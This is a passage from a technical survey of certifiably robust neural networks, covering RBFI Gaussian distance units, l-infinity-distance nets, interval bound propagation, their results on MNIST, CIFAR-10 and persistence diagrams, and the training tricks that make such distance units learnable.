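Suppose the attacker can place input i anywhere between lᵢ and rᵢ. The function gᵢ rises until xᵢ reaches wᵢ and then falls, so its lowest value on the interval is at one of the two ends. Its highest value is 1 if the interval contains wᵢ, and otherwise the larger of the two end values. If aᵢ is the lowest value and bᵢ the highest, the output must lie between

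minᵢ aᵢ and minᵢ bᵢ.

The attacker can reach both limits. To reach the lower limit, the attacker only has to move the input with the smallest aᵢ away from its centre value. Reaching the upper limit may require changing many inputs, because every input that keeps the output below that limit has to move closer to its centre value. For the complement, the limits are 1 minus these two values, in reverse order.

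As an example, take a unit with three inputs. Each input may change by up to 0.1 but must stay between 0 and 1.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value x | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Centre w | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scaling factor u | 3 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Scaled difference | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Gaussian g | 0.914 | 0.779 | above 0.9999 |
| Lowest g within the budget | 0.698 | 0.570 | above 0.9999 |
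| Highest g within the budget | 1 | 0.939 | above 0.9999 |

Input 2 has the largest scaled difference, so the output is 0.779. Input 3 is halfway across the pixel range from its centre value but has no visible effect. The attacker can move the output anywhere between 0.570 and 0.939, the minimums of the last two rows, but not outside that range.

The formula printed in Agrawal and colleagues' technical report takes the maximum over i at both ends of the interval, where the derivation above takes the minimum. In this example, the printed formula gives an interval from just above 0.9999 to 1, which excludes the unperturbed output of 0.779, so it cannot support a proof. Their reported provable accuracy is a valid guarantee only if their program took minima, and it is unclear from the report whether it did.

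With the correct rule, the proof for a whole network works the same way as in ordinary interval bound propagation. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the proof takes perhaps two or three times as much computation as evaluating the network once.

### Why the intervals can stay narrow

The sensitivity bound for de Alfaro's four-layer network guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 0.011 per pixel. Intervals can prove robustness to much larger changes, because they take into account where on its curve each Gaussian operates. The curve is nearly flat at the centre and far from it, so a perturbation has little effect in either place.

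An idealized network of AND units shows how much this matters. Let every pixel and every centre value be 0 or 1, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.2. A unit matches if all its relevant inputs agree with its centre, and mismatches if at least one is the opposite. The interval rule then gives these limits, depending on the scaling factor that all relevant inputs share:

| Layer | Match, factor 2 | Mismatch, factor 2 | Match, factor 3 | Mismatch, factor 3 |
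|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 0.852 | at most 0.077 | at least 0.698 | at most 0.003 |
| 2 | at least 0.916 | at most 0.055 | at least 0.439 | at most 0.013 |
| 3 | at least 0.972 | at most 0.035 | at least 0.059 | at most 0.176 |

With a factor of 2, the two cases move further apart at every layer, much as a digital circuit removes noise from a voltage. The Gaussian's steepest slope is 1.7, so a bound based on that slope would predict that the perturbation grows. With a factor of 3, the perturbation does grow, and by the third layer the ranges overlap and the proof fails. A trained network has many different scaling factors and centre values, so its behaviour will be less regular than in either case. The calculation still shows why an upper limit on the scaling factors matters so much, and why a network of these units can have a poor Lipschitz constant and still allow useful proofs.

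### Accuracy on handwritten digits

The main experiments used networks with layers of 512, 512, 512 and 10 units, trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images. The networks received each image as a list of 784 values, with no information about which pixels are neighbours. RBFI networks trained for 30 epochs on unperturbed digits classified 96.96% of the test digits correctly, averaged over five runs. Sigmoid networks reached 96.88% and ReLU networks 98.62%.

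The RBFI network misclassified about 304 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 138 for the ReLU network. It also had about twice as many parameters, roughly 1.86 million compared with 0.93 million, because each unit has both a centre value and a scaling factor for every input.

The benefit was in provable accuracy, which Agrawal and colleagues report as above 83% in their abstract and over 80% in the body of the text. These figures are for an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.2, or 51 of the 255 brightness levels. Attacks of the same size reduced the ReLU networks' accuracy to below 5%. If the program used the correct interval rule, this is a striking result for networks that were trained without perturbed images and without any reward for narrow intervals.

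Agrawal and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on adversarial images. For budgets from 0.05 to 0.25, the provable accuracy of the RBFI networks was higher than the accuracy of these ReLU networks under attack. The comparison favors the ReLU networks in one respect, because provable accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. But these ReLU networks were a weak baseline. They had no convolutional layers, and Agrawal and colleagues trained each of them once, for ten epochs. The convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially kept 89.3% accuracy under attack at the larger budget of 0.3.

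A comparison with linear units trained to keep their intervals narrow would have been more informative. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, report that such training gave large networks better verified accuracy than any earlier method. Agrawal and colleagues' results show that RBFI units allow proofs without special training data. Because they did not test linear units trained this way, their results do not show that RBFI units allow better proofs than linear units can.

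### Convolutional networks and colour images

De Alfaro's 2018 paper and the 2019 technical report both name convolutional networks as the next step, but neither includes experiments with them or with colour images. The three researchers do not appear to have published such experiments since, so the evidence for RBFI units still comes from one dataset of handwritten digits.

MNIST suits these units unusually well because its pixels are nearly all black or white, whereas photographs contain many intermediate values. With a scaling factor of 3, a unit centred on a brightness of 0.45 still outputs 0.91 when the pixel is at 0.55, so it barely distinguishes the two values. A factor of 10 would lower that output to 0.37, but a perturbation of 8/255 could then change the output by up to 0.27 in the first layer alone. Convolutional layers might help by combining pixels into features that are easier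 to separate, though nobody seems to have tried this with RBFI units.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues come closest to this design, but their Gaussian units use a weighted ℓ2 distance instead of the largest coordinate difference. They add blocks of these units to a convolutional network. Each block computes the distance from the feature values at one position in the image to several learned centres, using a learned matrix to determine how much each combination of features counts. The network places the results alongside the ordinary convolutional features. Perturbations of many features can therefore still add up, both within the distance and through the ordinary features.

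The blocks did not reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.4% with the blocks and 99.3% without them. After 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.1, the network with the blocks had 81.6% accuracy, compared with 13.7% for the original network. On chest X-rays, five steps of a similar attack reduced the accuracy of the network with the blocks from 74% to 65%, and that of the original network to 0%. The X-ray test set had only 200 images.

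Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tested networks on outlining skin lesions in colour photographs. With Gaussian units, the network's score fell by 1.6% after 10 iterations of an attack and by 6.4% after 30. With adversarial training, the next best defence, it fell by 9.4% and 13.5%. Gaussian units can therefore work in convolutional networks and on colour images, but these results do not prove that they resist attacks. The drop in score quadrupled when the attack ran three times as long, and an even longer attack might have done more damage.

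## Networks in which every unit computes an ℓ∞ distance

The RBFI unit passes an ℓ∞ distance through a Gaussian, and its learned scaling factors can make the output change faster than the input. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues dropped both the Gaussian and the scaling factors. Their unit outputs

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

where w is a learned point and b a learned bias. The unit finds the coordinate in which x differs most from w and adds b to the size of that difference. In an ℓ∞-distance net, every unit has this form and takes the outputs of the previous layer as its input. The class scores are the negatives of the final outputs, because a small distance means a close match.

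An ℓ∞ distance contains absolute values and a maximum, so it is non-linear without an added function such as ReLU. Its graph is a V with one input and an upside-down pyramid with two. Linear units need the added function because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without it many layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could.

### Why the network cannot amplify a perturbation

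Take two inputs x and x′ whose ℓ∞ distance is r. The proof that their scores differ by at most r has three steps:

1. **One unit.** By the triangle inequality, the distances from x and x′ to w differ by at most r. The bias cancels, so the two outputs also differ by at most r.
2. **One layer.** Every unit's output changes by at most r. The ℓ∞ norm of the layer's change is the largest of these changes, so it is also at most r.
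3. **The whole network.** The next layer receives two inputs that differ by at most r, so the first two steps apply again, and so on up to the scores.

Because every unit computes an ℓ∞ distance, the network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm for any parameters, width and depth. One ordinary forward pass on an input x therefore gives a certified radius of M/2, where M is the margin at x.

Anything placed between the layers must preserve the guarantee. Batch normalization doesn't, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges every difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the mean subtraction. At test time, the network subtracts an average stored during training, which acts like a fixed bias and doesn't affect the proof.

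### A two-layer network worked by hand

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a two-layer network that assigns an input to the class of the nearest stored example. This works well for the small problem of deciding whether two numbers between 0 and 1 are the same (both low or both high) or different (one low and one high), which no single weighted sum with a threshold can solve.

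The first layer has four units without biases, whose learned points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their outputs d₁ to d₄ are the distances from the input to these four corners. The second layer has two units with a bias of −2:

- "Same" has the learned point (2, 2, 0, 0).
- "Different" has the learned point (0, 0, 2, 2).

No distance to a corner exceeds 1, so the largest coordinate difference for "same" is always 2 − d₁ or 2 − d₂. Adding the bias leaves minus the smaller of d₁ and d₂, so the score for "same" is minus the distance to the nearer of its two corners. The score for "different" is computed in the same way from the other two corners. Here the outputs serve directly as scores, without a further minus sign, and the higher score determines the predicted class.

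| Input | d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄ | "Same" | "Different" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The network classifies (0.9, 0.2) as "different" with a margin of 0.6, so the certified radius is 0.3. Lowering the first number by 0.2 moves each score by only 0.1. If the attacker also raises the second number by 0.2, each score moves by 0.2, the most that the proof allows. The scores tie when both numbers have changed by 0.3, and changing both by 0.35, to (0.55, 0.55), changes the answer to "same".

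The certificate is exact at this input because a single perturbation can lower the winning score and raise the runner-up score, each by the full size of the perturbation. In a trained network with many layers, such a perturbation often doesn't exist, and the true radius is then larger than M/2.

### An ordinary network on top

A 1-Lipschitz network has to limit how much its output can change relative to its input for all inputs, even those that look nothing like a real image. Zhang and colleagues considered this stricter than necessary. In a second design, they removed the final layer of the ℓ∞-distance net and fed the outputs of the layer before it, called features, into a small ordinary network called the head. The head has 512 linear units followed by tanh, a smooth function with values between −1 and 1, then one linear unit per class.

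The head isn't 1-Lipschitz, so the margin no longer gives a certificate. However, the ℓ∞-distance net still guarantees that a perturbation of the image within a budget of ε changes each feature by at most ε. The proof for an image x runs as follows:

1. Compute the features z of the unperturbed image.
2. Replace each feature by the interval from zᵢ − ε to zᵢ + ε. Together these intervals form a box that contains the features of every permitted perturbed image.
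3. Pass the box through the head with interval bound propagation (IBP).
4. Check that the correct class beats every other class throughout the box.

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues bound the difference between two scores directly, which gives a tighter result than bounding each score separately. Suppose a value h in the head lies between 0 and 1, the correct class scores 2h + 0.5, and a rival scores h. The correct class's score then lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and the rival's between 0 and 1. Because these intervals overlap, separate bounds can't prove that the correct class always scores higher. The difference between the scores proves it, because it equals h + 0.5, which is at least 0.5.

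The box stays the same size however many ℓ∞ distance layers precede the head, but changes can add up again inside the head. At a budget of 8/255, a linear unit that reads 5,120 features with weights of average size 0.01 can shift by about 1.6, a large change for a unit followed by tanh. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the hybrid on the worst scores that the intervals allow, as Gowal and colleagues had done for ordinary networks, which encourages narrow intervals in the head. The proof is somewhat pessimistic because the box contains many combinations of features that no perturbed image can produce.

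### The 2021 experiments

The plain ℓ∞-distance net had five layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small grey pictures of clothing, and six for CIFAR-10. Each hidden layer had 5,120 units, and every unit took all the outputs of the previous layer as input, giving the CIFAR-10 network about 121 million learned coordinates. As with the RBFI networks, the design included no information about which pixels were neighbours. The hybrid used the same hidden layers below its head.

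Zhang and colleagues compared both designs with the best certified training methods for ordinary networks. The strongest of these were CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with tighter linear bounds during training, and a faster variant that uses loss fusion. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The attack used 20 steps of PGD, and all figures are percentages.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Unperturbed | Under attack | Certified |
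|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | CROWN-IBP | 98.18 | 93.95 | 92.98 |
| | ℓ∞-distance net | 98.54 | 94.71 | 92.64 |
| | Hybrid | 98.56 | 95.28 | 93.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CROWN-IBP | 84.31 | 80.22 | 78.01 |
| | ℓ∞-distance net | 87.91 | 79.64 | 77.48 |
| | Hybrid | 87.91 | 80.89 | 79.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP, loss fusion | 46.29 | 35.69 | 33.38 |
| | ℓ∞-distance net | 56.80 | 37.46 | 33.30 |
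| | Hybrid | 50.80 | 37.06 | 35.42 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP, loss fusion | 27.86 | 20.52 | 15.86 |
| | Hybrid | 21.82 | 18.09 | 16.31 |

The plain network's certified accuracy was slightly below the best earlier result on all three datasets where Zhang and colleagues tested it, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was higher, by more than ten points on CIFAR-10. This is a good result for a network trained without perturbed images, whose robustness can be proved from its margin alone. The hybrid exceeded the best earlier certified accuracy on all four datasets, though only by small amounts on MNIST and TinyImageNet.

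On CIFAR-10, the head raised certified accuracy from 33.30% to 35.42% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 56.80% to 50.80%. The training loss may be largely responsible for the drop. For CIFAR-10, the loss included only the worst case for perturbations of up to 8.8/255, whereas for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the head did not lower accuracy, it gave equal weight to the unperturbed images.

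The head may not have made the CIFAR-10 network more robust, either. The plain network's true robust accuracy lies between 33.30% and 37.46%, and the hybrid's between 35.42% and 37.06%. These ranges overlap, so the gain in certified accuracy could come entirely from a tighter proof. This could also be true on TinyImageNet. The hybrid had higher certified accuracy there than an ordinary network that needed 33 times as many operations, but the ordinary network was six points more accurate on unperturbed images and also did better under attack.

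The only other 1-Lipschitz network in the comparison was a GroupSort network, which combines constrained linear layers with sorting. It certified 2.0% of the MNIST digits. Zhang and colleagues suspect that repeatedly forcing its weights back within their limits made training difficult. It was also far smaller, with about 3 million operations per image compared with 83 million for the ℓ∞-distance network, so size could explain part of the gap.

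A convolutional hybrid reached 34.30% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than the fully connected one, while using more than four times as many operations. Zhang and colleagues reused the fully connected network's training settings, so this preliminary test doesn't rule out a benefit from convolution. The result is still surprising, because information about neighbouring pixels helps ordinary image classifiers so much.

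Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on how often a trained ℓ∞-distance net fails on new images under attack. The bound adds the share of training images with small margins to a term that grows with the depth and the square of the width and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images. Unlike earlier bounds for Lipschitz functions, it does not get worse as the number of pixels grows. But for six layers of 5,120 units and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the second term exceeds 500,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound is therefore of no practical use for networks this size, and the evidence that they generalize comes from their results on test images.

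### Where these results stand now

In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the need for a head cast doubt on whether ℓ∞-distance nets were better than ordinary networks for certified robustness. In response, they trained the same plain architecture differently, which raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.30% to 40.06% without a head.

Ordinary networks have still not caught up at this budget. Melis and colleagues' 2026 distillation method reaches 35.84% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about the same as the 2021 hybrid. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) omits this benchmark from its comparison of recent progress because Lipschitz-based methods have been the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

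At 2/255 the order reverses. Melis and colleagues certify about 65% with ordinary networks, compared with 54.12% for the retrained ℓ∞-distance net. Limiting how fast the scores can change helps most against large perturbations, because against small ones it mainly restricts what the network can learn. On MNIST at 0.3 the differences are now minor, with Melis and colleagues reaching 93.98%, less than one point above the 2021 hybrid.

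### Certifying topological summaries of data

Brau and colleagues point out that the proof for a 1-Lipschitz network works for any kind of input with a suitable distance, not only images. Other researchers have used it to certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues, 2025) applies ℓ∞-distance nets to persistence diagrams, which summarize the shape of a set of points.

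For points in a plane, such a diagram comes from growing a disc around each point. As the discs grow, they merge and enclose holes, which they later fill. The diagram records the disc sizes at which each hole appears and vanishes, and the difference between them is the hole's lifetime. Long-lived holes usually reflect the overall shape, while short-lived ones are often noise.

The bottleneck distance measures how much two diagrams differ. Each hole in one diagram either pairs with a hole in the other or shrinks to a lifetime of zero, with its two values meeting at their midpoint. The distance is the largest change in any single value, under the pairing that minimizes this largest change. Like the ℓ∞ norm, it depends only on the largest change, regardless of how many values change.

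Agerberg and colleagues turn a diagram into a vector called a stable rank. In the version behind their reported results, this vector simply lists half of each hole's lifetime, from the longest to the shortest. If the diagram moves by a bottleneck distance of ε, both ends of a lifetime move by at most ε. The lifetime then changes by at most 2ε and its half by at most ε. A hole that appears or disappears contributes an entry of at most ε, and sorting doesn't enlarge the changes. The step from diagram to vector is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and so is an ℓ∞-distance net that takes this vector as input. The whole system, the Stable Rank Network, has a certified radius of M/2 in bottleneck distance. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed.)

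The test data, ORBIT5K, consist of 5,000 sets of 1,000 points. A simple formula generates each set, and the classifier must identify which of five parameter values the formula used. Agerberg and colleagues trained a network with layers of 1,200, 700, 300, 80 and 5 units. They compared it with their own version of PersLay, an ordinary neural network for persistence diagrams, and attacked the PersLay version with a gradient-based search. The table gives accuracies in percent.

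| Bottleneck distance | PersLay, under attack | Stable Rank Network, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unperturbed) | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| 0.00001 | 27.4 | 79.6 |
| 0.01 | 27.4 | 78.8 |
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 74.6 |
| 1 | 24.8 | 51.3 |

The Stable Rank Network was about five points less accurate than PersLay on unperturbed diagrams, but its robustness was guaranteed for over half of the test set at a perturbation distance of 1. That distance is substantial, since diagrams from the same class differ on average by 0.9 to 5.0, depending on the class. The comparison favours PersLay, because only the Stable Rank Network's robustness figures are guarantees.

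PersLay probably collapses at a distance of 0.00001 because an attacker can add holes with lifetimes close to zero, which hardly change the bottleneck distance but may strongly affect an ordinary network. In a stable rank, such holes become entries close to zero, so the conversion to a vector may itself provide much of the protection. Agerberg and colleagues report no test of stable ranks followed by an ordinary network, so it is unclear how much the ℓ∞ distance units add beyond making a proof possible.

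The certificate also applies to the diagram, not directly to the points. Existing theorems limit how far a diagram can move when every point moves slightly, so a guarantee for small shifts of all the points should follow. But an attacker can drastically shorten the lifetime of a large hole by adding one point in its middle, and a small certified radius does not protect against that.

In *A Closed-Form Persistence-Landmark Pipeline for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification*, Majhi, Mitra and colleagues (2026) present a more recent classifier for the same data. They certify that a classifier built from limited training data agrees with the one that unlimited data would produce. The certificate does not cover deliberate perturbations, and its conditions did not hold on ORBIT5K.

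### Detecting adversarial inputs

A known Lipschitz constant can also help detect attacks. If an attacker changes a network's prediction with a perturbation of size ε, the perturbed image can't have a certified radius larger than ε, because the original image lies only ε away and has a different prediction. A system that rejects every input with a certified radius of ε or less will therefore catch all successful attacks of size up to ε, but it will also reject many harmless inputs.

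*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reduces these false alarms. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 include SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz successor to the ℓ∞-distance net that also uses sorting. At the smaller of two perturbation budgets, a detector based on SortNet's certified radii rejected 22.0% of unperturbed images. A sharper test based on the same Lipschitz constant rejected 10.5% and still caught every attack. At a budget three times as large, the two detectors rejected 59.0% and 31.5% of unperturbed images, respectively.

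## Why distance units are hard to train, and the remedies

Gradient descent trains a network by computing the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter and adjusting the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A parameter whose derivative is zero does not change. Distance units that take a maximum are hard to train because, for any one image, nearly all their parameters have a derivative of zero. If a Gaussian follows the maximum, as in RBFI units, many of the remaining derivatives are tiny.

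### Sparse and vanishing gradients

In an ℓ∞ distance unit, the derivative is non-zero only for the input that differs most from the learned point and for the matching coordinate of that point. During training, the unit therefore passes the error gradient back to only one unit in the previous layer, which passes it to only one unit in the layer before that.

In the six-layer ℓ∞-distance net for CIFAR-10, feedback from each class score thus reaches only six learned coordinates, one per layer. The loss function used in 2021 compares two scores, so one image can affect at most 12 of the network's roughly 121 million coordinates. Even if all 50,000 training images affected different coordinates, they would reach only 600,000, or 0.5%. This count leaves out normalization, which links the images in a batch, but it agrees with Zhang and colleagues' observation that fewer than 1% of the parameters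 changed in an epoch when they trained such a network directly.

The Gaussian causes a different problem, which is that its derivative can become too small for training. An RBFI unit outputs e^(−z), where z is the largest squared scaled difference between any input component and its centre value. The derivative with respect to z, −e^(−z), shrinks quickly in size as z grows. If a pixel is black (0), its centre value is 1 and its scaling factor is 3, then z is at least 9 and the derivative is at most about 0.0001 in size. One such mismatch among 784 pixels is enough that training hardly moves the unit's centre.

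### Pseudogradients for RBFI units

De Alfaro's remedy keeps the unit's output exactly as it is but replaces two derivatives during training. The first substitute is −1/√(1 + z) in place of −e^(−z). The two agree at the centre, but the substitute shrinks far more slowly:

| z | Size of true derivative | Size of substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.32 |

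The second substitute is for the derivative of the maximum. Let zᵢ be the squared scaled difference for input i, and y the largest of these squares. The true derivative is 1 for the largest square and 0 for all others. De Alfaro uses e^(zᵢ − y) instead, so inputs whose squares are close to the largest also receive feedback.

In the earlier three-input example, the scaled differences were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.005, so their squares are 0.09, 0.25 and almost 0. The true gradient reaches only the second input. The substitute multiplies the feedback to the three inputs by 0.85, 1 and 0.78. The third centre value still hardly moves, because the calculation also multiplies its feedback by the square of the scaling factor, which is only 0.01 for that input.

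The exact formulas don't seem to matter much. De Alfaro found that (1 + z)^(−α) worked well for α between 0.2 and 0.8, and that many variants of the second substitute, in which a constant multiplies the exponent, also worked.

*SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) describes the general technique, straight-through estimation, which dates to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptrons of 1957. The network computes the original function but is trained with the gradient of a smoother one. The paper warns against applying the technique separately to two functions whose outputs are then multiplied. If one function outputs exactly 0, it blocks the other's substitute gradient. RBFI units avoid this problem because they apply the exponential to the maximum instead of multiplying the two.

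De Alfaro compared the two kinds of training on MNIST, with 30 epochs each. By then, accuracy had stopped improving in both cases.

| Layers | True gradients (%) | Pseudogradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 512, 512, 512, 10 | 86.35 | 96.79 |
| 256, 256, 256, 10 | 85.12 | 96.63 |
| 128, 128, 128, 10 | 83.25 | 95.80 |
| 256, 256, 10 | 82.94 | 95.60 |
| 128, 128, 10 | 82.40 | 95.00 |

Pseudogradients added between 10 and 13 points in every network and made the results more consistent. For the smallest network, the standard deviation between runs fell from 3.72 points to 0.29. De Alfaro did not test the two substitutes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

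### Can training stop in the wrong place?

Pseudogradients don't necessarily lead to a minimum of the loss. A step may increase the true loss, and the pseudogradient may be zero where the true gradient isn't. De Alfaro argues that common methods such as momentum also depart from the true gradient, and that stopping at such a point is "exceedingly rare" in practice. The comparison with momentum is not entirely convincing, because momentum averages true gradients over many steps and so comes to rest only where the true gradient is zero. Pseudogradients don't guarantee this.

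Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that training with pseudogradients can end away from a minimum, and they tested how much this affects accuracy. After accuracy had levelled off, they switched to true gradients. Accuracy on the training images rose, which suggests that training with pseudogradients had stopped short of the best available solution. Accuracy on the test images improved only slightly. A gradual transition from pseudogradients to true gradients brought no significant improvement either. Stopping short of a minimum therefore seems to matter little on MNIST, though it might matter more on harder datasets.

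Research on spiking networks gives some reason for caution about replacing a unit's true derivative with another. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) examines this substitution in a small network of sigmoid units, whose true gradient is available for comparison. The substitution made the gradient larger and changed its direction, and the paper warns that the mismatch can make weight updates effectively random. A smaller step size easily offsets the larger gradient but does not correct its direction.

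Attackers can use pseudogradients too, so a test of an RBFI network's resistance should include attacks based on them.

### From ℓp distances to the ℓ∞ distance

Zhang and colleagues chose a different remedy for ℓ∞-distance nets. During most of the training, they replace the ℓ∞ distance in every unit with the ℓp distance

(|x₁ − w₁|^p + |x₂ − w₂|^p + … + |xₙ − wₙ|^p)^(1/p).

For p = 2 this is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and as p grows it approaches the ℓ∞ distance. Every coordinate that differs from the learned point now has a non-zero derivative. Compared with the coordinate that has the largest difference, a coordinate whose difference is a fraction q as large has a derivative of q^(p−1):

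| Difference as share of the largest | p = 8 | p = 100 | p = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 50% | 0.008 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At p = 8, many coordinates receive useful feedback, but at p = 1000 only those almost tied for the largest difference do. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs at p = 8, then raised p exponentially to 1000 over 650 epochs, doubling it about every 93 epochs. They used the true ℓ∞ distance for the last 50 epochs. The finished network therefore contains only ℓ∞ distance units, so the margin certificate applies to it.

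The optimizer also needs adjusting. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a parameter with very small gradients can still move at a normal speed. However, Adam adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and at large p most gradients are so small that the usual constant of 10⁻⁸ would dominate the divisor and nearly stop the parameter. They recommend 10⁻¹⁰ in their follow-up. They also shorten Adam's memory of past gradients to a tenth of the default, because the network's function changes as p rises and old gradients become misleading.

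### Normalization, initialization and weight decay

Three further changes adapt standard training techniques to distance units.

A distance is never negative, so its average is well above zero. If the input is all zeros and the learned coordinates are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, a unit with 5,120 inputs outputs about √(2 ln 5120) ≈ 4.1 on average. Each layer adds a similar amount, so the outputs grow steadily with depth. Subtracting each unit's mean output, the only step of batch normalization these networks keep, removes this growth. Zhang and colleagues report that subtracting the mean helps training, but their ablation study, in which they add one technique at a time, doesn't include it.

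Changing the initialization can make deeper networks easier to train. With random starting values, ten-layer networks reached only 58.7% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 63.0% for five-layer networks. More layers should make the training images easier to fit, so the problem must have been in the optimization. Zhang and colleagues therefore make each layer start out by copying its input. In unit j, they set the j-th coordinate of the learned point to −10 and leave the others random. The difference in that coordinate is xⱼ + 10, which is larger than all the others, so the unit outputs xⱼ + 10. Subtracting the mean then removes the constant. With this initialization, training accuracy rose with depth, from 65.9% for five layers to 68.8% for ten. Test accuracy barely changed, at 56.6% and 57.2%.

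Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squared ℓ2 norm of the parameters, shrinking each one in proportion to its size. This makes sense for a linear unit, because the ℓ2 norm of its weights limits its output. The size of an ℓ∞ distance depends instead on the ℓ∞ norm of the learned point. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize the squared ℓp norm, using the same p as the units. As p rises, the penalty concentrates on the largest coordinates.

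The table shows the effect of these techniques on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The hybrid version has an ordinary network on top.

| Training | Unperturbed (%) | Certified (%) | Hybrid, certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three techniques below | 28.21 | 7.02 | 27.76 |
| ℓp relaxation | 55.63 | 32.56 | 29.71 |
| ℓp relaxation and copying initialization | 56.15 | 32.71 | 35.02 |
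| Both, with ordinary weight decay | 53.64 | 29.01 | 32.49 |
| Both, with ℓp weight decay | 56.80 | 33.30 | 35.42 |

For the plain network, the ℓp relaxation produces nearly all of the improvement. The copying initialization adds only 0.15 points there but more than 5 in the hybrid. Ordinary weight decay is clearly harmful. ℓp weight decay helps slightly, and Zhang and colleagues dropped it from their later training method without any apparent loss.

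### The hidden cost of the relaxation

Pseudogradients don't change the function the network computes, but the ℓp relaxation replaces it with a different one for most of training. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues showed that this replacement has a serious side effect.

Suppose an attacker changes each of a unit's d inputs by at most ε. The ℓp norm of this change can be as large as (d · ε^p)^(1/p) = d^(1/p) · ε, and the unit's output can change by the same amount. Each layer can therefore enlarge an ℓ∞ perturbation by a factor of d^(1/p), and L layers can enlarge it by up to

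d^(L/p).

With d = 5,120 and p = 8, the factor is about 2.9 per layer and about 605 for six layers. Zhang and colleagues give 568 for their CIFAR-10 network because its first layer has only 3,072 inputs. Each doubling of p reduces the six-layer bound to its square root, so it falls from 605 to about 25 at p = 16 and about 5 at p = 32. At p = 1000 it is 1.05.

An upper bound of this kind can be far too pessimistic, so Zhang and colleagues also searched for perturbations that come close to it. They took a trained network, set p back to 8 and used PGD to find the largest change in a score for perturbations of 1/255. Around the average test image, the scores changed by more than 120 times the size of the perturbation. This shows that the amplification is real, but the experiment used parameters from the end of training, so it doesn't show exactly how sensitive the network was early in training.

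This amplification undermined the original loss function, the hinge loss. The margin M is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so it is negative if the network misclassifies the image. The loss is θ − M if the margin is below a target θ, and zero otherwise. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin above 2ε certifies the image, so a target slightly above 16/255 should suffice for a budget of 8/255. But at p = 8, the Lipschitz bound is 568, so even a margin of 80/255 gives a guaranteed radius of less than a tenth of one brightness level.

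With a low target, many images can therefore reach zero loss early in training while still lying close to a class boundary. As p rises, the amplification disappears and the margins shrink. The loss then becomes positive again, but by then the gradients are too sparse to correct the network. This explains why the first experiments needed a target of 80/255, five times the theoretical minimum. Lower targets reduced certified accuracy even on the training images.

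The target was so high that only 1.62% of the training images had a margin above it at the end of training, and even after 4,000 epochs the share was below 2.5%. For nearly all images, the loss was then simply θ − M, so training maximized the average margin regardless of the target or the perturbation budget. Certified accuracy depends on how many images have a margin above 2ε, so a network can raise its average margin without raising certified accuracy if it improves images that are already above 2ε.

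### A loss that changes during training

Zhang and colleagues kept the ℓp relaxation and replaced the loss with

λ · cross-entropy(s · scores) + min(max(1 − M/θ, 0), 1).

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, converts the network's scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. It never reaches zero, so minimizing it keeps increasing the margins, however strongly the network amplifies its input.

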